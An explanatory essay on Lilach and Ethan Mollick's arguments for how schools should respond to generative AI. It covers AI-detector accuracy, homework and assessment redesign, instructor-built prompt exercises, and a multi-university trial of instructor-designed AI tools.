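# Lilach Mollick on how schools and instructors should adapt to generative AI

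## Lilach Mollick's work and the three premises of her argument

Lilach Mollick is an education specialist at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. She writes and speaks about teaching with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. She has done most of this work with Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who teaches entrepreneurship. She holds a doctorate in education and a master's degree in professional writing from New York University, according to her Wharton Interactive staff biography, *Lilach Mollick*. She was director of pedagogy at Wharton Interactive, a group that makes teaching games and simulations, and then became co-director of Wharton's Generative AI Lab. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *About Us* now lists her as co-founder and senior research fellow, with Ethan Mollick as faculty director.

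Before Lilach Mollick worked on AI, her team spent years building simulations that let people practice skills before they needed them, such as pitching to an investor, negotiating or interviewing. She described this work to Sarlin and Kornell in *AI Hype and Reality in Education with Ethan and Lilach Mollick*, an episode of the podcast Edtech Insiders. Each simulation took developers, instructional designers and fiction writers a good deal of time. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she said, the team saw that a single written instruction could do 60 to 65% of what they had been doing by hand. She therefore came to AI as a designer of practice exercises, and she tends to consider what teachers could build with it before considering how students could misuse it.

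### Her texts, and who is speaking in them

The main texts are all joint work with Ethan Mollick:

- December 2022: *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots*, with three class assignments
- February 2023: *Why All Our Classes Suddenly Became AI Classes*, an article for Harvard Business Publishing
- March 2023: *Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms*
- June 2023: *Assigning AI*, on seven ways students can work with AI
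- 2023: a five-part video course for instructors and students, still available through Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Practical AI*
- April 2024: *Instructors as Innovators*, on teachers who build their own AI exercises
- June 2024: *AI Agents and Education*, with four further co-authors, on a simulator for practising investor pitches

She appears to have published nothing on teaching since then. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* (2024), a list of projects last updated in August 2026, includes a piece on a student AI studio but gives no authors. Ethan Mollick has kept writing, and *The Next Phase of AI* (Mollick, 2026) includes an extract from a new book that he wrote alone. Her published views therefore date from 2022 to 2024, and some of them concern tools that no longer exist in the same form.

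Joint authorship makes it hard to say which ideas are hers. Nothing in the papers shows who contributed what. The talk that sets out the three premises was a session of the online course AI 101 for Teachers, and its transcript has no speaker labels. The speaker who begins "as Ethan mentioned" and then gives students four rules for using AI is presumably her, and the one who teaches entrepreneurship to MBA students is Ethan Mollick. Most of the remaining lines could be from either of them. The podcast transcript has speaker labels, but it was produced by a machine and has errors such as "ChaCha TV" for ChatGPT, so its exact wording is unreliable. She has also spoken alone, for instance at a session announced in the University of Virginia's *Practical AI for Educators and Students*, but the announcement is only a few lines long. The sensible rule is to credit the pair with anything joint or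 unlabelled, and to credit her alone only where a label or the context identifies her.

The Harvard Business Publishing article is easily confused with *All my classes suddenly became AI classes*, a similarly titled post on the newsletter One Useful Thing. That post is Ethan Mollick's first-person account of three courses he was teaching in early 2023, so it can't substitute for the joint article. This account of the argument is based on the papers and the talks.

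### Models, prompts and hallucinations

The argument relies on some technical background. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

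A prompt is the set of instructions given to the model. It can be one line, or several pages when a teacher designs an exercise. In the podcast, Lilach Mollick said that a model without such guidance makes a poor tutor because its explanations don't account for what the student already knows. A teacher can describe what the student knows in the prompt.

Models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote, because a likely continuation of a text isn't necessarily true. The first of the four rules for students in the AI 101 talk is therefore that they are responsible for their own work and should check any source, number or fact the AI gives them.

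### "AI is undetectable"

The talk opens with three "guiding principles", which are that AI is undetectable, ubiquitous and transformative. The first two alone make a case for changing homework, because if every student has AI and no teacher can tell who used it, an essay written at home is no longer good evidence of what the student can do. The third implies that waiting will not help.

In the talk, the pair said without qualification that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from AI, "just don't work". They called them worse than useless because they lead to false accusations against honest students, especially those who speak English as a second language. If they are right, schools can't use software to enforce a rule against AI in homework, and those that try will punish innocent students.

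The two claims here need separate tests. A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it fails to flag.

In 2023 the claim about second-language writers had good support. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native writers for an English proficiency test. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged 18 of them, and only two were flagged by none. For essays by American eighth-graders the average was about 5%. The likely cause was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Second-language writers often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable and so more like a machine's. *Computational Approaches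 to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which restates the study, adds that the false flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the human-written essays.

Detectors have since changed. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran one current commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays in *Different Time, Different Language*. It flagged 23.1% of the second-language essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement, but the error rate is still indefensible for a disciplinary tool. Something other than predictability must account for the remaining gap, because the scores no longer tracked it. In Czech, the main subject of the study, they found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

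Other tools do much better on general text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. With the cut-off at the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the free detector 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero did about as well. Originality.ai missed as many as 37% of the passages from one model. Pangram's zero errors on 1,992 human passages are statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 700 on such text.

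These were news stories, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés; none were student essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closest to covering student work. It reports low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on real application essays from before ChatGPT. The rates rose considerably when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI use, and rose again when calculated per applicant, since applicants submit several essays.

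Detectors vary widely, however. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before 2023, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a native speaker made some detectors more likely to flag the same manuscript and others less likely. One of the three researchers works for the editing firm that supplied the data, and they did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, but a teacher who picks a free detector online could easily choose one with a high false positive rate.

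#### Disguised text

All of this applies to AI text that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero missed around half or more of the rewritten passages in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer ones and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still performed well.

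A student may not need a humanizer to evade AI detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave three models from 2026 five passages by a given author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. When the models got a plain request with no samples, the same detectors caught almost everything. Any student has five old essays to paste in, but each detector still caught more than four in five imitations overall.

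Text that a student drafts and AI then polishes is even harder to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged about 80% of academic writing that AI had refined, and GPTZero flagged about 49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the teacher allowed. The leading tools can disagree even on ordinary text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI, and the two tools disagreed on 118.

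#### What a flag proves

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Bassett and colleagues, whose 2026 paper the Mount Royal working group cites, point out that the meaning of a flag then depends on how many students use AI. If that share is *p*, the chance that a flagged paper really is AI work is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

This comes to 48% when 1% of the class uses AI, 96% when 20% does, and 99% when 50% does.

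The pair's second premise therefore weakens their first, because the more widespread AI use is, the more likely any given flag is to be correct. But an instructor doesn't know *p*, and honest students still bear all the risk of a false accusation. A score also gives no one anything to check, whereas a plagiarism report points to a source that both sides can read.

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its AI detector from Turnitin, the company whose plagiarism software many universities use. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, told instructors that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through it in one autumn. At a 1% false positive rate, that would mean about 1,485 false flags, a slightly high estimate because it treats every piece as honest. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university hearing boards' AI cases ended without a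 finding of responsibility because the detector's score was the only evidence. Some faculty objected to losing the tool. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, complains that the change came mid-semester without warning and that little support remains for online and writing-heavy courses.

Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested Turnitin. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that the company replied to the charge of bias with its own finding that the second-language gap appears only in texts under its 300-word minimum. Turnitin also tells universities not to act against a student on the basis of a score alone.

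The best AI detectors of 2026 catch nearly all AI text that a student pastes in unchanged and rarely flag human prose. "They just don't work" is wrong about these detectors, though it was a fair summary of what teachers could buy in 2023. The practical advice still holds in a narrower form: a school shouldn't convict anyone on the basis of a detector score. Schools don't need detectors for supervised writing. The case that detectors are unfair to second-language writers has weakened, but Plagramme's 23% is too high to dismiss, and neither of the two strongest tests included second-language students' essays.

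### "AI is ubiquitous"

The pair used "ubiquitous" to mean that AI was widely accessible. They said in the talk that people in 169 countries could use Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and that teachers and students therefore had the most powerful AI available. Schools therefore can't assume that AI is a problem only for a few well-equipped students. Wide access also gives teachers a reason to learn the tools, since "your students are using this anyway".

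The argument depends on students using AI, not just having access to it. In the podcast, Ethan Mollick said that surveys showed almost all students using AI. The admissions study found that AI-written essays were widespread among real applicants, who have good reason to want to sound like themselves. AI is also built into ordinary writing software, and the Mount Royal group notes that most students can't easily tell where Grammarly's grammar checking stops and its text generation starts. A student can now use AI without deciding to, which makes AI ubiquitous in a stronger sense than the talk described.

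The claim about equal access is weaker. Even as described in the talk, the free version of ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, and students got GPT-4 by paying for it or by using Bing, where Microsoft offered it free. Equal access therefore depends on companies continuing to fund free use.

The fact that students use AI also isn't enough to show that teachers should use it. The pair concede that students took shortcuts long before ChatGPT, with Google and with each other's essays, but nobody concluded that teachers should assign copied essays. Teachers can't ignore AI when its use is so widespread, but the right response could be either to bring it into the lesson or to design the lesson so that AI has no part in it.

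### "AI is transformative"

The third premise is partly a forecast. The pair expected AI to change how people live, work and learn, and said the version teachers had was "probably the worst AI you're ever going to use". They said it might improve fivefold or tenfold, but that they had "no idea" how fast. If the forecast is right, a school that designs its assignments around AI's current weaknesses will have to redesign them every year. Lilach Mollick drew the same lesson in the podcast, saying that nobody should wait and that people should build for a future with better technology.

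That part has held up, and the transformation has happened for homework and grading. The talk treats GPT-4 as the state of the art, but models several generations newer have replaced it. Davis warned instructors at Washington State that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can pass many university assessments.

The other part of the premise is that AI will make teaching better. Lilach Mollick was more specific about this with Sarlin and Kornell than in the talk. She told them that schools are constrained by having one teacher for any number of students, and that AI offers a "line of sight" to giving every student a tutor, a mentor or a partner for role play. This was a hope about tools that hardly existed yet. In the same conversation, Ethan Mollick said that almost none were in use, and compared AI to steam power, which does nothing until someone builds the gearing.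 AI's ability to pass exams has already changed what they measure, but only classroom trials can show whether it can also teach.

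## What should change in homework, assessment and class time

In the AI 101 for Teachers talk, the pair told teachers that AI could now do all the homework they assign. They suggested that teachers paste their own assignments into a chatbot, look at the results, and reconsider the learning goal of each one, especially essays. Whether it matters that AI can do an assignment depends on what the assignment is for.

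The claim was bold in 2023 and is now close to literally true. In August 2026, an MIT committee concluded that AI can complete almost all of the written assignments the university sets its undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The committee wanted faculty to be able to change a curriculum without waiting a year for several other committees to review it.

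### Practice and proof

Teachers set homework partly as practice and partly as proof of learning. A student who solves twenty equations gets better at them through the effort, and nobody needs the answers afterwards. Proof depends on the finished work, such as an essay the teacher reads to find out what the student can do. Most graded homework serves both purposes, and AI damages them in different ways.

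Homework can still help students learn when AI is available, as long as they do the thinking themselves. In *The Homework Apocalypse*, a newsletter post from July 2023, Ethan Mollick cites a study of eleven years of college courses. Doing the homework improved test grades for 86% of students in 2008 but for only 45% in 2017, when more than half were looking up answers online. AI makes this shortcut easier, and students may not notice that they are taking it. In a later post, *Against "Brain Damage"*, he describes an experiment at a Turkish high school. Students who used plain GPT-4 for homework thought they had learned a lot, but scored 17% worse on the final exam than students without it. Prompting the model to act as a tutor eliminated the drop.

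When AI use goes undetected, even honest essays become poor evidence of what students know. A course at Brown University shows how far grades can differ from students' knowledge. *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026) reports that economist Roberto Serrano offered take-home exams in spring 2026, after a gunman had killed two people on campus. Enrolment rose to 86, from a usual maximum of 30. The midterm average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, although Serrano had made the exam harder. He then held the final in person, and the average fell to 48. Of the 40 students with a perfect midterm, 22 dropped the course or didn't turn up.

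The two exams differed, and the take-home format may have attracted students who didn't plan to study much, so it's impossible to say exactly how much of the fall AI use caused. Still, Serrano had learned almost nothing from the midterm about who understood the material.

One response is to separate the two purposes, so that students practice at home for little or no credit and prove what they have learned under supervision. But without a grade, many students may not be motivated to practice. Education Next's *No Homework?* cites an *Education Week* survey in which 40% of teachers said they had assigned less homework over the past two years. Of those, 47% said one reason was that students refused to do it, and 29%, or only about 12% of all teachers surveyed, cited reliance on AI or other technology.

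The pair's first answer, in December 2022, was to keep graded homework and build AI into it.

### The three assignments of December 2022

Mollick and Mollick (2022) published three assignments in *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots* within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. Each uses the model's faults as teaching material and assumes that students already know something about the topic.

In the assignment on evaluation, the student acts as the teacher. ChatGPT writes an essay on a topic from the course, and the student keeps telling it what to correct, add or support with evidence. The prompt requires a quotation from an expert by the third paragraph, which gives the student something to check, since models of that time often invented quotations. The student hands in the prompt, the first essay, every suggestion and the final essay.

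Another assignment targets the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works until one has to explain it. The student asks the AI for the steps in a process and then corrects the list by adding at least one step, removing at least one and explaining what the AI missed. The pair's example is how someone earns a PhD. ChatGPT listed the GRE, an admissions test, as a requirement of most programs, although many have made it optional. It mentioned coursework only at the end, as something that might be left over, and it omitted the dissertation proposal.

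The remaining assignment is about transfer, applying what one learned in one setting to a new one. Students often fail at this because they remember the surface details of an example and miss its structure. Someone who can compare percentages in math class may not recognise the same problem on a food label. The pair recommend giving students many varied examples, which AI can produce with little effort, though its examples can contain mistakes.

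#### The Abilene Paradox

Their example for transfer is the Abilene Paradox, in which a group agrees to something most members privately don't want, because they are afraid to object or want to please the others. Students paste a prompt into ChatGPT asking it to demonstrate the paradox in three scenes: the first chapter of a book about aliens trying to land on Earth, a poem, and a dialogue for the TV comedy *Community*. The prompt also asks for detailed descriptions and sophisticated writing, and tells the model not to describe its own behavior.

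In ChatGPT's alien story, the crew can't agree on a landing site. One alien suggests the desert, another objects that it is too hot and dry, and a third says the cities are too crowded to land in without being seen. They argue for hours while the ship hovers. ChatGPT ends with a correct definition of the Abilene Paradox and presents the aliens as an example of it.

The aliens in the story aren't caught in the paradox, which requires people to hide what they want and then make a decision that goes against it. They state their objections openly and never decide anything, so they are just having an ordinary disagreement. A student who has only memorised the definition could easily miss this, because the story's definition is right and only the application is wrong.

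The pair discuss only the aliens, but the *Community* dialogue has a fault too. The friends agree to a trip that none of them wants, which is closer to the concept. But several of them first say that they don't want to go, and the paradox depends on people keeping quiet.

The student ranks the three scenes from most to least correct and defends the ranking in three or four paragraphs. For the worst scene, the student also explains what the AI got right, what it got wrong and how to make the scene more sophisticated. A good answer might propose that every alien privately prefers the ocean but praises the desert because it thinks the others want to go there, and that the ship lands in the desert. If all three scenes seem right, the student picks one and explains how it shows every aspect of the concept.

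The teacher grades the student's diagnosis and proposed repairs, not the quality of ChatGPT's story. In the other two assignments, the final essay or list still counts, but the teacher also examines which facts the student fixed, which misconceptions they removed and what evidence they added. The teacher learns far more about the student from these corrections than from a finished text that a machine largely wrote.

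### What better models do to the design

The design depended on AI doing mediocre work. The Mollicks wrote that the essay exercise takes advantage of the AI's "lack of insightful analysis". By July 2023, Ethan Mollick was writing that making students responsible for the AI's errors had worked well in his own courses with GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4's errors were often so subtle that an instructor had to look carefully to find them.

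A current model can write a correct alien story. The Abilene exercise still keeps some of its value, because explaining why a good example works is also useful practice. The PhD exercise loses more of its value, because students must remove a step even when every step belongs.

The more serious problem is that a student can paste the three scenes and the teacher's questions back into the model and ask it for the ranking, the paragraphs and the suggested repairs. In 2022, a model that had just misapplied a concept was bad at identifying its own mistake, but a model in 2026 can write the critique as easily as the story. In the Masters of Scale interview *Your ‘AI crisis’ is totally normal but you’ll be fine*, Ethan Mollick describes using an AI that makes mistakes on purpose for students to correct. This gives students errors to find again, but they can still ask a second AI to find them.

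Personal reflections are also vulnerable to AI. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) reports on a course of 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell. A student could paste a project specification into an AI tool and get back a working program within seconds, or the reflection meant to accompany it. Pisan required students to use AI in the course but insisted that reflections be in the student's own voice, though he concedes that a model can imitate that voice.

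Agents go further, because they operate websites as well as write text. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from California's community colleges, warns that an agent can log into Canvas, the course website many colleges use, find the required work and complete it for the student. A physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison told an agent to take a modern physics exam as a test student, and according to the slides *Agentic AI*, it aced the exam and showed all the working. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes giving an agent access to a practice Canvas account, where it immediately started completing quizzes.

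In early 2026 an entrepreneur launched Einstein, an agent built to connect to Canvas. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes *Inside Higher Ed* on the launch and on agents that can complete entire online courses. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), relays a *New York Times* report that some Americans hand whole online courses to an agent while they play games or scroll on their phones. Neither source gives the number of students who do this. Because agents can complete these courses, an unsupervised online course can no longer certify that a particular person learned anything, and an AI detector can't help with a multiple-choice quiz.

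### Transcripts, peer review and debriefs

In *Instructors as Innovators*, Mollick and Mollick (2024) acknowledge that students might let AI do the work and learn less as a result. They offer methods that "may help mitigate this risk".

Their successor to the Abilene exercise is about groupthink, in which a team's desire for agreement leads to bad decisions. The AI writes a scene, and the student explains in conversation whether it illustrates groupthink. The prompt tells the AI not to define the concept or give away the answer, but in the pair's sample output the AI defines groupthink in its first message. Even when a prompt works, it applies only to the chatbot that receives it, and the student can open another.

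The safeguards outside the prompt matter more. The exercises come after students have learned the topic, so they have some basis for judging the AI. Students submit a written reflection and a link to the whole conversation. When they write a case study with AI, classmates work through the case and assess it. The pair call for an in-class discussion or debrief after simulations, where the instructor asks what happened, what the student would do differently and where the AI went wrong.

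A student could fake most of this at home. Prior knowledge helps an honest student but is no evidence that a dishonest one did the work. A transcript shows that a conversation took place, but a second model may have written the student's half. AI can also write the reflection, the case study and the classmate's review of it. The debrief is much harder to fake if the instructor asks follow-up questions and students can't consult a device, though a quiet student can still sit through a sixty-person discussion without revealing anything. Ethan Mollick once had Bing read a business case and write a paragraph to say if called on in class, and he found the result quite solid. He advised keeping the exact discussion topic secret until class.

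Some courses now combine AI chat transcripts with in-class work. In the course described in *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), students submit their chats with an AI instructor, then meet in groups of four to write multiple-choice questions on the week's material. At Harvard, one policy lecturer has a chatbot conduct oral exams and instructors assess the transcripts, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s New Playbook for Teaching with AI*. If students take such an exam unsupervised, its transcript has the same weakness as any other chat transcript.

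### Moving practice and exams into class

The joint papers treat class time as one option among several. In the 2024 paper, an instructor can run a simulation in class and discuss it, or assign it as homework and collect the transcript. The talk calls for rethinking essays but doesn't say where students should write them.

Ethan Mollick goes further on his own. In *The Homework Apocalypse* he called in-class essays a stop-gap and flipped classrooms "likely the best approach" in the long term. In a flipped classroom, students watch videos, read or work with an AI tutor at home, and use class time for exercises and discussion. He also told Sarlin and Kornell that blue book exams, handwritten in paper booklets, still have value. Lilach Mollick doesn't appear to have made either argument, though both fit the in-class debriefs she co-designed.

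Good evidence supports active learning, in which students solve problems or discuss in class instead of only listening. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman et al., 2014) pooled 225 studies of undergraduate courses. Students in active classes scored on average 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests than students in lecture classes, which would move an average student to about the 68th percentile of the lecture group. About 22% of students failed in active classes, compared with 34% in lectures.

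However, the comparison was with lectures, not practice at home, so it supports using class time for exercises but doesn't show that exercises help more in class than at home. *Against "Brain Damage"* also mentions a Harvard physics experiment in which students learned more from a well-prompted AI tutor than from active classes. Supervision is therefore easier to justify when students are being assessed than when they are practicing.

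Students in a flipped class can also avoid some of the preparation by having AI summarise the reading. Supervised writing takes class time that flipped teaching needs for discussion. Education Next's *Will ChatGPT Unflip the Classroom?* made this point in January 2023, calling the return of writing to the classroom a step back from flipped teaching.

#### What instructors have changed

Instructors have changed their courses in different ways. Cawley (2026), in *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*, reports that a Berkeley professor has given up on homework grades and online exams. The course in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests. Pisan instead abolished the midterm and final, which had made up 40% of the grade in 2023. Group exercises in class now count for 20%, weekly projects for 40% and a team project for 40%.

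Pisan then asked the students to design a fair grading policy for a course like theirs. Among the groups whose weightings he has on record, all but one brought back some proctored, handwritten, oral or quiz-based assessment, and four gave such work roughly 60 to 70% of the grade. Homework earned credit only for completion. Pisan calls this the strongest challenge to his design. The evidence is limited because only seven groups took part and the exercise had already shown them models with oral defenses and proctored exams. But these students were in the fourth week of a course without exams, and most groups wanted a check that AI couldn't pass for them.

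#### Time, staff and access

Class hours are limited. When time ran short in Pisan's course, the weeks he had set aside for building a small language model, the part several students had wanted most, went to team projects instead.

Frequent tests also mean more marking. In the course with weekly tests, students needed correct feedback before the next week's material, so the instructor had AI agents do the repetitive work and reviewed every draft before it reached a student.

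The economist DeLong (2025) prefers that students write the essay at home and then come in to talk about it. This keeps the long piece of writing, lets students use AI as they will at work, and still tests whether they understand what they submitted. A writer he quotes warns that face-to-face exams take an enormous investment up front. Staffing adds to the difficulty. Economist Writing Every Day's *The Empire Strikes Back against AI Cheating* gives the example of an instructor with four sections of 100 students each. At ten minutes per student, one round of interviews would take about 67 hours.

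Center for Engaged Learning (2025) warns that blue books and in-class writing are "not a panacea". Timed handwriting is hard on students with some disabilities and on second-language writers, the group most often falsely flagged by AI detectors. In-person exams also exclude people who chose an online course because they work, care for someone or live far away. Colleges can monitor these students' exams remotely, but Constantin (2026), in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, notes that the EU's AI Act classes exam-monitoring software as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. For fully online courses, a local test center or a live video interview would be a more reliable check than another take-home assignment, though either would cost money.

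## Why instructors should experiment and build their own AI exercises

Students will still do some of their practice outside class, with AI at hand. In *Instructors as Innovators*, Mollick and Mollick argue that instructors should decide what that AI does and build the exercises themselves.

They start from the fact that a language model follows instructions in plain English, so a teacher can make an interactive exercise without code or a programmer. Writing those instructions takes skills that teachers already have, such as breaking a task into steps, judging whether a student understands and adjusting when the student doesn't. Teachers also know things about their own classes that a software company can't, such as which idea confuses students every year, and they can see afterwards whether an exercise helped. The pair conclude that instructors should control the AI tools in their classrooms,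 and that schools shouldn't impose a ready-made product on them.

In her conversation with Sarlin and Kornell, Lilach Mollick said that teachers and managers who can break down what they know into steps for a beginner are already good at prompting, so teachers have a head start. She argued against waiting because AI comes with no instruction manual, and only an expert in a subject can find out how well AI handles it, which takes hours of trying it on different tasks. She also asked people to share what had failed as well as what had worked.

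The claim about skills is only partly right. A teacher in a classroom can see that a student is confused and change course, but someone writing a prompt has to anticipate the confusion. Models also go wrong in ways that students rarely do. According to the paper, a model may get stuck in a loop or refuse a task it can do. Some of the suggested remedies, such as giving an example, are ordinary teaching, but a teacher would learn others, such as telling the model that it is capable of the task, only by using AI. The paper therefore gives teachers a good reason to experiment, though being good at teaching doesn't by itself make them good at writing prompts.

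These premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A company knows less about any one class, but it can test a tool on thousands of students and pay people to fix it. A teacher with thirty students can't easily tell whether an exercise helped or the class just had a good week. We would need trials to find out whether a teacher's knowledge of the class makes up for these disadvantages.

### The negotiation simulator

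The paper's fullest example is a prompt for practising negotiation. It casts the AI as a friendly mentor who also plays the other party, and it works as follows:

1. The AI asks how much negotiating experience the student has and invites any background the student wants to share, one question at a time.
2. It offers three different scenarios. The student might sell a product with a known market price, bargain over a painting in a gallery or ask for a raise. A medical student who mentions medicine should get scenarios to match.
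3. It tells the student what they want, what price to aim for and what happens if there is no deal. Then it describes the scene and announces that the role play has begun.
4. It plays the counterpart. The prompt tells it not to settle too quickly, and to raise the stakes if the student is doing well. After six turns it pushes the student towards a final decision.
5. It names one thing the student did well and one to improve, and gives advice for real negotiations.
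6. It offers to keep talking, but mainly through hints and leading questions.

The prompt ends with a short lesson on negotiation for the AI to draw on. It includes the zone of possible agreement, which is the overlap between what the two sides would accept. If a seller won't go below $800 and a buyer won't go above $1,000, any price in between could work. If the seller's limit is $1,100, there is no overlap and the student should walk away. The AI mustn't be too accommodating, because a counterpart who always gives in would teach students that every negotiation ends in a deal.

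An instructor in another subject keeps the structure and replaces the questions, scenarios and lesson. The six-turn limit exists because models tend to drift in long conversations. In the class debrief that follows, students also discuss whether the scenario was realistic and whether they noticed any bias.

The exercise suits practice much better than grading. Two students can start from the same prompt and get scenarios of very different difficulty, as the paper acknowledges, and the same model both plays the opponent and judges the result.

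### Testing a prompt before students use it

The pair say that no prompt is guaranteed to work at any given time, and they list checks for teachers to run before using one in class. The teacher goes through the exercise several times to see whether the AI follows every step, keeps track of a long conversation and gives sensible advice at the end. The teacher also plays a strong student, a struggling one, one who argues and one who just asks for the answer. The last check is to try the prompt on the model the class will use, because models can respond differently to the same prompt.

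For example, with one tutoring prompt in the paper, GPT-4 asked questions that tested the student's understanding, while Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Advanced tended to ask "Do you follow?", even though the prompt warned that students might not be able to judge this. The pair added a blunt rule that the tutor must never ask students whether they understand. It must get them to explain the idea in their own words and give examples, because beginners don't know enough to recognize what they have missed.

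Giving away the answer is another common fault. In *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI*, Bray (2024), who teaches MBA students at Northwestern University, found that the hints ChatGPT made up usually gave the full answer, so he had to write the hints into the prompt. Otherwise he recommends fairly loose instructions, because too much detail can make the model perform worse. The Mollicks' prompts are much more prescriptive, so a teacher has to find the right amount of detail by trial and error.

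### Blueprints and the pitching simulator

The paper offers blueprints for teachers who lack the time or experience to adapt a long prompt. A blueprint is a prompt that makes the AI act as an instructional designer. With one blueprint, the AI asks the teacher about the topic, its key elements and where students get stuck, then writes a tutoring prompt. The teacher pastes this into a new chat, tests it and edits it. Another blueprint produces assistants for the teacher's repeated tasks, such as turning recorded lectures into summary sheets.

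A blueprint spares instructors from writing a prompt themselves, but they still have to test it. In the paper's example, the AI writes a prompt for a tutor on startup pitching that asks what the student already knows, compares a pitch to a story and sets a new scenario once the student has grasped the basics. But the prompt omits one of the paper's own safeguards, the rule against asking students whether they understand.

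More ambitious designs still need programmers. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) describes PitchQuest, a prototype in which students practise pitching a company to an investor. One AI agent coaches the student, another plays the investor and a third gives feedback. Two more summarise the results for the instructor, first by student and then for the whole class. The investor agent keeps hidden notes on what is missing from the pitch, and the software signals when it should end the conversation. PitchQuest took less time to build than the team's earlier simulations, which often took months or years, but it required developers as well as teachers. Lilach Mollick told Sarlin and Kornell that her lab was working on an open-source platform that would let educators create such experiences without code.

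The team also found that the AI handled pitching and negotiating well but had trouble with conflict, ethical dilemmas and difficult conversations. Those might be the situations instructors most want students to practise in a safe place.

Neither *Instructors as Innovators* nor the PitchQuest paper claims to show that students learn more this way. Mollick and Mollick call their exercises demonstrations and "not a final, tested solution", and they ask for experiments that isolate the effect on learning. The PitchQuest paper says comparisons with other teaching methods are still needed.

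### The 19-university trial

The best test of the general idea came in November 2026. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design whatever AI tool they thought would help their own students. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Most classes taught applied quantitative subjects such as statistics, optimization and data analysis.

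Each instructor first wrote a proposal. Simply allowing ChatGPT on homework didn't qualify, but a homework assistant built around the course materials did. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait a term. Many instructors built tutors, coaches that asked questions, or assistants that explained course material. Eight classes used role play with characters such as a skeptical investment analyst or a demanding executive.

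The researchers measured learning with supervised, in-person exams that kept AI out. They compared each class with its own earlier terms, and then compared the changes. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (AI classes now − same classes before) − (waiting classes now − same classes before).

This removes lasting differences between instructors, as well as anything that affected all the classes in a given term.

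| Outcome | By student, in SD (95% interval) | By class, in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Engagement | −0.07 (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.10) |

A gain of 0.26 SD would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The two learning figures come from the same classes, so they aren't independent evidence. They differ mainly because the class averages include students who didn't consent to share their individual scores. Both intervals exclude zero, but the class-level one barely does, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to half a standard deviation.

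The learning result is based on 4,768 students in 44 class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). The researchers excluded 23 other class-terms, ten of them because their exams weren't secure against AI. They hadn't planned on excluding classes for that reason, but the decision is easy to defend because an exam taken with AI doesn't measure what the student has learned.

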